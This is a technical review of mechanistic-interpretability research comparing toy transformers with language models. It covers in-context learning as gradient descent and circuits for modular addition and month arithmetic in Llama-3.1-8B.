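The toy comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023). In the main experiments, each prompt contains ten input-output pairs and a query input. Each input $x_i$ is a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1, and the output is $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, where $w$ is a hidden list of random weights. Every prompt uses a new $w$, so the model has to infer the function from the pairs. The training loss measures only the error on the query's output. Each token holds a whole pair, and the simplest model is a single head of linear attention (attention without softmax), with no MLP. The head's output is a sum of the values $v_i$, each multiplied by $k_i \cdot q$.

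Suppose a separate linear model, with all its weights at zero, takes one step of gradient descent on the same $N$ pairs. Its squared error is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and the gradient at $w = 0$ is $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives the weights $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for a query $x_q$ is

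$$\hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

A linear attention head computes exactly this if its keys are the inputs $x_i$, its values are the outputs $y_i$, its query is $x_q$, and its output matrix multiplies by $\eta/N$. The head does not need to compute the updated weights explicitly.

The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit $y = 2x$. For the query 3, the first pair contributes 2 × (1 × 3) = 6 and the second 4 × (2 × 3) = 24. Half their sum is 15, so the prediction is $15\eta$, which equals the correct answer, 6, when $\eta = 0.4$. If the second pair is (3, 6) instead, the same learning rate gives 12, although the function has not changed. The head's learning rate is fixed in its weights, so at best it works well on average across prompts.

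Von Oswald and colleagues found that training produces this solution. On 10,000 new prompts, the trained head and the gradient step made almost the same predictions, and those predictions responded almost identically to small changes in the query. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained weights with the hand-built ones did not raise the loss. The trained head and the gradient step also got worse together when inputs were larger than in training. These shared errors are good evidence that the algorithms match, since many methods would give similar answers on familiar prompts.

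Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that one gradient step is the best a single layer of linear attention can do on average when the inputs and hidden weights follow standard normal distributions. The ideal method for this task is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, but it requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which the layer cannot do. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the layer's best solution is a gradient step that rescales those directions.

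Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear functions with more complicated ones, including random neural networks, but the best layer still took one gradient step on a linear regression problem. The algorithm therefore depends heavily on what the layer cannot compute. A language model with dozens of layers and softmax attention does not have the same limits, so the proof gives little reason to expect the same algorithm there.

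### Deeper toys and softmax attention

The match with gradient descent weakens as the toy model gets closer to a standard transformer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that linear-attention models with several layers outperformed gradient descent run for one step per layer. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step matched these models well, but needed ten extra tuned parameters for a five-layer model. Models with softmax attention and layer normalisation aligned less closely with the construction. When inputs and outputs occupied separate tokens, as words do in text, a two-layer model used its first layer to join each output to its input, much as a previous-token head would. With only one layer left for learning, the model performed like one step of gradient descent.

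Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the equivalence to softmax attention and to classification. Their prompts contained labelled points on a sphere, and the model had to classify a new point. They showed that one softmax layer can carry out a step of kernel gradient descent, in which the similarity between two points falls off with distance, and that trained one-layer models use this solution. The learning rate adapts to the prompt. Apart from a constant factor, the score for each class is

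$$\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot x_q/\sigma^2}},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. This is an average of the labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the query. It could equally well be described as attention to similar examples, so calling it gradient descent says less about the mechanism than it did for linear attention.

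Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) dispute that larger toys use gradient descent at all. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, they trained more than 30 softmax transformers, with up to 18 layers, on functions of the form $ax + b$. When $a$ and $b$ had a standard deviation of 1, as in training, a 12-layer model's squared error rounded to 0.0. At a standard deviation of 10, its error was 73.5, while averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave an error of 4.0.

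Gradient descent would not fail this way. If it starts from zero with fixed learning rates, its predictions are proportional to the outputs in the prompt. Making the functions ten times as large would therefore multiply its squared error by about 100, so an error below 0.05 would rise to at most about 5. Naim and colleagues found instead that their models' predictions stayed within limits close to the largest and smallest values in training.

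*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) favours a faster algorithm than gradient descent, one that also uses the curvature of the error, as Newton's method does. Akyürek and colleagues, who studied the regression task in parallel with von Oswald's group, found behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) still described it as unclear whether claims from simplified settings carry over to standard transformers trained on the same regression task, so the algorithm may fail to transfer even from one toy model to another.

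### Objections from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights, whatever the task. The toy model trained on regression supports the first claim, but Shen and colleagues argue that it offers little support for the second.

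Their main reason is that the toy and language models have different training objectives. The toy is trained directly to learn in context, because every training sequence is an in-context learning problem of the kind used to test it. A language model is trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, most of which does not consist of worked examples followed by a query, so its ability to learn from examples in context is a by-product.

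Shen and colleagues also argue that the hand-built weights differ greatly from those of a real model. At the scale of LLaMA-7B, an early language model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's key and query matrices would be zero, a far larger share than is close to zero in the real model. This is a weak argument, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would make most of those zeros nonzero without changing what the layer computes. Their objection to the factor $\eta/N$ is stronger, because the toy is always given the same number of examples, so training can build $1/N$ into the weights, while a language model has to work with any number of examples, including none.

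The researchers then tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AG News, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic, in ten different orders. The model's output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J showed the same pattern. This rules out an exact equivalence with batch gradient descent, although a model could still run an approximate version that gives some positions more weight than others.

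In their broadest test, Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B's answers when given one to eight examples in its prompt with its answers after fine-tuning on the same examples. They used four datasets and measured accuracy, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two outputs had in common, and the similarity of the probabilities on those shared tokens. On AG News with four examples, in-context learning and fine-tuning differed on all three measures. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the outputs much less than switching from in-context learning to fine-tuning did.

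Accuracy also differed, with fine-tuning on eight examples reaching between 36 and 49%, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach between 65 and 75%, comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. With one example, some version of gradient descent roughly matched the accuracy of in-context learning on every dataset, but the version was different for each dataset and the output probabilities still differed from those of in-context learning. On AG News, the gap between the two methods was similar in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and in LLaMA-7B, so it does not seem to depend on model size within this range.

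Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model often recognises a familiar task from the examples and then applies what it learned in training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It tested language models on artificial formal languages, where prior knowledge should help less. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in most models when the test strings came from the same language. Fine-tuned models also performed similarly to one another, whereas in-context learning performance varied widely, even within a model family.

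These comparisons mostly test the idea that reading examples is like fine-tuning the language model itself. Von Oswald and colleagues instead proposed that the transformer's activations implement a much smaller model, and that only this smaller model learns. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, and found similar gaps. But their choices of matrix were plausible guesses, and they could not search every part of the network that might contain the smaller model.

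### Why similarity scores need an untrained baseline

Dai and colleagues reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change the internal activity of language models in similar ways. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) later repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and adding a baseline with random weights. An untrained model cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause.

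One measure was the cosine similarity between the changes that the two procedures make to the attention layers' outputs, which is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. On five datasets, the trained model scored between 0.04 and 0.17, and the untrained model between 0.04 and 0.18. The original version of the measure also normalised the vectors in a flawed way, which could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. On a second measure, based on attention patterns, the trained model did clearly better on some datasets but not others.

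Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that during a forward pass, each layer can use information only from earlier layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the update to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones, which raised the average score on attention outputs from 0.10 to a still low 0.17. The regression toy largely avoids this problem, because the small linear model it implements has no later layers.

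A mathematical equivalence can have the same weakness as a similarity score. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is the same as that of a change to the block's MLP weights. Let $a_0$ be the attention layer's output for the query token without the context, $a_C$ its output with the context, and $W$ the first MLP matrix. Ignoring residual connections, the required change is

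$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a_0)\,a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $a_0$ gives $W a_C$, so the MLP receives what it would have received with the context present. Each new token in the prompt adds to $\Delta W$, and each addition can be written as a gradient step on some loss.

The result covers softmax attention and any prompt, but it also holds for random weights, so it does not show whether a model learns from its context. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient-descent form follows from simple algebra, since any series of additions can be written that way. Their finding that the implicit weight changes resembled real fine-tuning is more informative, but it comes from transformers trained on linear regression, which are the same kind of toy model.

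### Next-token prediction and the training data

The toy's training differs from a language model's in both loss and data, and theoretical work has partly separated these two differences. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the hypothesis to next-token prediction, proposing that training on this task produces a gradient-based learner in the forward pass. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved a version of this for sequences in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix. Under a certain condition on the data, a one-layer linear model trained to predict the next vector learns to estimate the matrix with one gradient step.

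Next-token prediction therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning gradient descent. But these sequences all follow the same kind of linear rule, so each is still a regression problem. The narrow data may be a bigger obstacle to transfer than the form of the loss.

Studies of toy models trained on regression confirm that the training data can change the solution a model learns. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on sets of linear functions of varying diversity. As diversity increased, the models switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in training to one that worked for all linear functions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a similar switch from memorising to generalising, in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls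 from urns. Von Oswald's toy is at the diverse end of this range, since it was trained on a new function in every prompt.

Text has a much less even mix of tasks than the toy's regression data. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) examines heavy-tailed training distributions, in which extreme tasks are relatively common. It finds that heavy tails make it easier to identify the right task when test conditions differ from training, but harm generalisation when training data is limited. The experiments used numerical processes, so they do not show which strategy a language model learns. A model trained on text could plausibly use one mechanism to recognise common tasks and another to work out rarer ones from the examples.

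Ordinary text also gives models practice at learning from context, so it differs less from the toy's training data than it might seem. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) examined phrases that follow a similar template within a passage, as items in a list often do. Removing these structures from the training data of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters significantly weakened their in-context learning, more than removing repeated word sequences or long-range dependencies did.

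*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect models to learn from context. If each training sequence comes from one of many sources, its early tokens carry information about the source, and a model that uses this information will predict the later tokens better. Next-token training therefore favors learning from context, but that learning need not work by gradient descent.

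### Regression in models trained on text

Language models can do regression from examples in a prompt. In *From Words to Numbers* (2024), Claude 3 came third out of 31 methods, just behind two versions of linear regression, on a dataset with three input variables, only one of which affected the output. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Akata, Voudouris and colleagues gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 examples of functions with between one and four inputs. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was set up using information about how the functions were generated, and were well below the error expected from copying the output of the nearest example.

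Models trained on text can therefore also do regression in context, and they do more than copy the nearest answer. But gradient descent, exact least squares and a similarity-weighted average of several examples can all produce low errors. Akata and colleagues also tried to infer what kind of function the models assumed, and found that rough functions best fitted their predictions. However, the same analysis gave the same result for a Gaussian process that assumed smooth functions. Good predictions, and even a statistical analysis of them, are thus poor evidence of which algorithm a model uses.

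Transformers can implement gradient descent in their forward pass, and a single layer of linear attention learns to do so when trained on random linear functions. This does not imply that a language model uses gradient descent when it reads examples, even if the task is regression. To show that it does, researchers would need to find the activations that hold the implicit model's weights or predictions, change them, and check that the final answer changes as it would under a gradient step. None of the language-model comparisons above included this test.

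## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer and arithmetic in language models

Addition allows a closer comparison between toy and large models than regression does, because researchers have looked inside both. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as points on circles. Language models trained on text also place numbers, months and weekdays on circles, but when researchers traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, they found a different method of addition from the toy model's.

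### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number $p$, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, $p = 12$ and 10 + 3 = 1. Angles also wrap around, since 420° is the same direction as 60°, so a network that turns numbers into angles needs no separate step for the wrapping. The toy model's embedding places each number $a$ on several circles. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and the embedding stores its coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$.

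Let $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ be the angles of the two inputs. The attention and MLP layers combine their coordinates according to the angle-addition formulas:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$, at angle $\gamma = w_k c$, the score

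$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$

For a given $c$, the terms $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants, so a matrix can compute this score as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$.

For 8 + 6 modulo 12 with $k = 1$, each step is 30°. 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). The formulas give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. This is the point for 2, at 60°, so the candidate 2 scores 1. But 1 and 3 each score 0.87, so a little noise could change the answer. A second circle with $k = 5$ puts neighbouring numbers 150° apart, and on that circle 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other candidate.

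With a modulus of 113, any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, close to the correct answer's score of 1, so the model needs several frequencies. Nanda's main model uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and a weighted sum of the five scores explains 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 respond mainly to one frequency, and replacing their activations with fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

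### Grokking

The toy model took a long time to learn this algorithm. It soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

Grokking in this toy model depends on a small closed dataset, heavy repetition and weight decay. The model trains on fewer than 4,000 of the possible sums, few enough to memorise, and sees all of them at each of 40,000 updates. Once it has memorised them, its errors provide very little further signal, so weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, has more influence. The circular algorithm gets the same training sums right with smaller weights than memorising requires, so weight decay gradually moves the model towards it.

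Nanda and colleagues followed this shift with two measures based on the five frequencies. One was the model's loss when they kept only those frequencies in the logits, and the other was its training loss when they removed them. The measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation**, up to epoch 1,400. The model learns the training sums without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation**, up to epoch 9,400. Removing the five frequencies does more and more damage on the training sums, so the model increasingly relies on them, but its performance on unseen sums hardly changes.
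- **Cleanup**, up to epoch 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen sums jumps.

The circular algorithm therefore develops gradually and is largely in place before the jump. The networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. When trained on a larger share of the possible sums, they generalised without a delay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, with about 8,939 sums for testing, and tries to avoid the memorising phase by restricting the network's geometry so that it has less capacity to memorise.

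Pretraining on text lacks most of these conditions. A language model trains on new text throughout pretraining, and much of that text appears only once or a few times, so there is no small, fixed set of examples for it to memorise first.

### The pizza algorithm

Even among toy models, circular embeddings do not determine how a network adds. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had standard attention, and the other always gave the two numbers equal attention. Both learned to place numbers on circles. The standard model used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

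The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint's direction is halfway between their angles, so doubling it gives the angle of the sum. In the example above, 8 and 6 sit at 240° and 180°, so their midpoint lies at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint.

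This fails when the two numbers sit opposite each other. Modulo 12, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The weakness shows up in the score for each candidate:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The pizza formula's score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that falls to zero as the two numbers being added approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the equal-attention model's embedding, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the model's logits, while the clock formula explained 75%. The model got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

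The clock algorithm multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and attention that depends on its input can help with this. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons (neurons that output zero for any negative input) can easily compute, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, they saw sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used embeddings that were not circular.

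The number of circles also depends on the architecture. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that one-layer MLPs use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. There are therefore several toy algorithms a researcher could look for in a language model, even when the toy task and training data are fixed.

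### Number circles and the helix in language models

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported that the number embeddings of several pretrained transformers have strong components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A component with period 10 repeats every ten numbers, so 4, 14 and 24 occupy the same position on its circle. These periods suit decimal numbers, since period 10 identifies the last digit and period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The toy model's circles instead all wrap round after 113 numbers, because its modulus is 113.

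Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a fuller description. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy. In their account, the residual stream represents a number $a$ through a linear component and four circles:

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]\quad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

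One circle and a line make a helix, because a point moves forward as it goes round, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix. It takes only nine values to describe.

They tested the helix by activation patching. They ran GPT-J on one addition problem, replaced the residual stream at the first number with the fitted helix's value for a different number, and measured how much the logit for the new answer rose. At the best layer, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the original helix's success does not come just from having enough parameters to fit any data. The original helix did less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5, and probably does not capture everything these models represent about numbers.

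For GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps of the computation. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs turn this into the answer. They concluded that all three models use a form of the clock algorithm. The main gap in their evidence is that they could not isolate the trigonometric step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, so the clock may be only one of several methods that Llama combines.

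Nikankin and colleagues studied much the same models and described the calculation as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, and each raises the logits of answers that fit its pattern. One neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range, and another when the answer has a certain last digit. No single neuron adds, and there is no general algorithm, but together the neurons often produce the right answer.

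The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires for sums ending in 4 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it could also belong to a group of neurons that together mark a position on the period-10 circle. The accounts differ on whether such neurons combine systematically. Neurons that implement a circle should together give a consistent direction for every sum, while separate rules can have gaps and overlaps. Settling this requires studying whole groups of neurons, as later work on Llama-3.1-8B has done.

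### Six months after August in Llama-3.1-8B

Language models seem most likely to use the toy model's algorithm for months, weekdays and hours. These are cyclic, so adding to them requires modular addition, and earlier work had found that language models arrange months and weekdays in circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" If the model used the clock algorithm, it would start at August on the circle of months and rotate by six steps, or 180°, to reach February.

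The model's mistakes suggest that it does not use the clock algorithm for month questions. It answered every question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, as in January plus four months. In a test with offsets of up to 24 months, its accuracy was 55% when the answer wrapped round into the next year. The clock algorithm does not explain this gap, because wrapping round a circle is no harder than any other rotation.

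Feucht and colleagues found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in an ordinary sum, and then maps 14 to February. The addition happens at the last token of the question, in the MLP of layer 18. To locate it, they trained a search procedure to find small subspaces of the residual stream (eight-dimensional for the month task) that carried the starting month, the offset or the answer. Just before this MLP, patching one subspace changed the starting month and patching another changed the offset, with success rates of 93.4% and 97.5%. Just after it, patching the starting month mostly failed, but a subspace for the answer had appeared.

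The circle of months is missing from this step. The researchers found the circle at the starting month's token in every part of the model they examined, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer month until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

The strongest evidence comes from patching between different tasks:

- **From sums to months.** When they took the answer subspace from "6+8=" and patched it into a month question at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any intervention.
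- **From months to sums.** When they patched from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The expected number came out in more than 60% of cases, if one includes a curious error in which the model added 100 and answered 114. The model never answered with a month.

The second result separates the two hypotheses most clearly. Patching could distinguish a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, although both correspond to March. This would have been impossible if the model had already reduced the sum modulo 12. Patching also revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions on month questions that the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, where the sum is 30. The model therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month. The search procedure had found the subspaces for months and sums separately, so it was not simply trained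 to make this transfer work.

The addition depends on a small part of the layer. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, whose outputs point strongly into the answer subspace for ordinary addition. The table shows the results of setting these neurons to zero and, separately, of setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero.

| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons removed | Only the 28 neurons kept in that MLP |
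|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, offsets of 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, offsets of 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, offsets of 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For "six months after August", the period-2 group indicates an even number, the period-5 and period-10 groups indicate a remainder of 4, and the period-20 group indicates 14. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the circle. When the researchers removed just the two period-2 neurons, the model shifted some of its probability to neighbouring answers, which have the wrong parity. Many of the neurons multiply a value that depends on the month by a value that depends on the offset, and Llama's gated MLPs make this multiplication easy.

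This evidence partly supports both earlier accounts. One of the two period-2 neurons responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, which on its own looks like a heuristic. But the groups work together across the range of sums, which the phrase "bag of heuristics" does not convey.

The researchers also tried to steer the model by changing the circles. They trained probes (simple linear readouts) on ordinary sums to find the directions for each period, then changed those directions on month questions to encode a different sum. For example, encoding 6 instead of 7 in "four months after March" should make the model answer June instead of July. On average this worked, but only when the researchers made the circles ten times their normal size. Success also varied between questions, with steering largely failing for "three months after January" but mostly succeeding for "seven months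 after January". Such a large change may take the model outside its usual range, so this experiment is weaker evidence about normal operation than the patching. Feucht and colleagues accept that changing these features alone may not fully override later computation.

The researchers also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model. The weekday results fit ordinary addition only if the model's numbering of the days is shifted by four, and they have no good explanation for the shift.

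Llama-3.1-8B has circular representations like the toy model's and uses them to add, but it runs a different algorithm on the task that most resembles the toy's. The toy's rotation automatically reduces the sum modulo 113, whereas Llama first adds in decimal and then converts the sum to a month. A shared representation therefore does not establish a shared algorithm. Even the two toy models with circular embeddings used different algorithms, the clock and the pizza. After finding a circle of months in a model, researchers still have to test which calculation uses it.

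Training data is a plausible reason for the difference. Web text contains a lot of ordinary addition, and a method that already works for numbers can also be used for months, weekdays and hours. The toy model was trained only on sums modulo 113. Llama also has enough layers to add first and convert the result later. We can't tell from one trained model which of these differences matters.

### Periodic spikes and usable structure

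Changing one factor at a time requires training new models. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Convergent Evolution*, using models of about 300 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They focused on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary.

They distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. One is a spike in the embeddings' frequency spectrum, which means that some part of the embedding varies with a given period. The other is whether a linear probe can tell from a number's embedding what remainder the number leaves when divided by that period, which for period 10 is its last digit. They scaled the probe scores so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100.

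A spike in the spectrum does not guarantee that a linear probe will work. Suppose a model stored each number as a single value, 5 times its last digit plus 60 times the number formed by its other digits, so that 3 became 15, 13 became 75 and 23 became 135. The last digit affects every value, so the spectrum has a spike at period 10. But when the stored values are placed on a line, their last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear probe can divide that line into at most ten stretches, one per digit, and each long stretch contains every last digit about equally often. For the numbers 0 to 999, such a probe can be right at most 10.9% of the time. Fu and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that a spike can be arbitrarily large without the remainders being linearly separable.

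Researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectra of number representations from every language-trained system they examined, including older word embeddings and non-transformer language models. The spectrum of how often each number appears in the training text has the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A spike by itself may therefore reflect number frequency rather than anything a model has learned about arithmetic.

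The probes' results varied much more. The table shows their scores for period 10. AdamW and Muon are optimisers, which determine how each update changes the weights. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

| Factor varied | Version | Period-10 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transformer, Muon, original text | 85.4 |
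| Optimiser | Transformer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| Architecture | Gated DeltaNet, Muon | 77.8 |
| Architecture | Mamba-2, Muon | 76.7 |
| Architecture and optimiser | Mamba-2, AdamW | 80.1 |
| Architecture and optimiser | LSTM, AdamW | Near 0 |
| Data | At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Data | Only 64 tokens of context | 72.0 |
| Data | Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Data | Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
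| Data | Numbers swapped with those from other texts | 28.8 |
| Data | Every number redrawn at random | Near 0 |

Usable structure therefore depends on data, architecture and optimiser together. A model learns it partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Swapping numbers between texts does so much damage because it disrupts the link between a number and its surrounding words. The best optimiser depends on the architecture, as Muon did better for the transformer and AdamW for Mamba-2. The LSTM had larger spikes than the transformer, but its probe did no better than guessing. Adding transformer-style residual connections raised the LSTM's score to 39.

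The spikes stayed almost unchanged with all the altered training texts, so a researcher looking only at the spectrum would have missed these differences. Fu and colleagues include Nanda's work among the studies that inferred modular structure from spectra, but the criticism is weaker there because Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and measured the effect on the toy model's answers.

Usable structure seems to help transformers learn arithmetic. When both transformers were trained further on sums of 6-digit or 9-digit numbers, the original learned faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. But redrawing the numbers also destroyed everything else a transformer could learn about them from the text, so the remainders may not be the only reason.

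The base-10 structure is common across model sizes. In eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V3, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 all scored above 98. For period 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4 and the others scored near or below zero. These models also differ in their training data, so parameter count may not be the cause of this difference.

In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained on text, the spikes and the probe scores both rose smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in the toy model. The circles in a language model may resemble those in a toy model even though they formed differently.

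### How tokenisation changes what a model learns

The way a tokeniser splits numbers can also determine whether training on arithmetic produces this structure. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 scored nearly perfectly on every model. When the numbers had up to three digits, which fit in one token, the probe scores were near zero and the spectra varied between optimisers and random starting weights.

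The reason is that splitting a number into tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition. To compute 612,700 + 200,500, the model has to produce the last token of the answer from 700 and 500, which sum to 1,200, so the token is 200 with 1 to carry. The first token is then 612 + 200 + 1 = 813. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, which encourages the model to learn periods that divide 1,000, including 2, 5 and 10. If both numbers and their sum fit in one token, the sum never wraps round. The training examples would then be the same whether the modulus was 1,000 or 1,111, so they give the model no reason to learn one set of periods over another.

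The single-token task is also closer to Nanda's because it has only about 500,000 distinct sums, which the models went through roughly 1,000 times. One of the two AdamW models grokked, with a late jump in accuracy on unseen sums, while the other never generalised. The multi-token models learned smoothly. Ordinary addition can therefore produce grokking when a model trains repeatedly on a closed set of sums, although in this experiment grokking depended on the random start.

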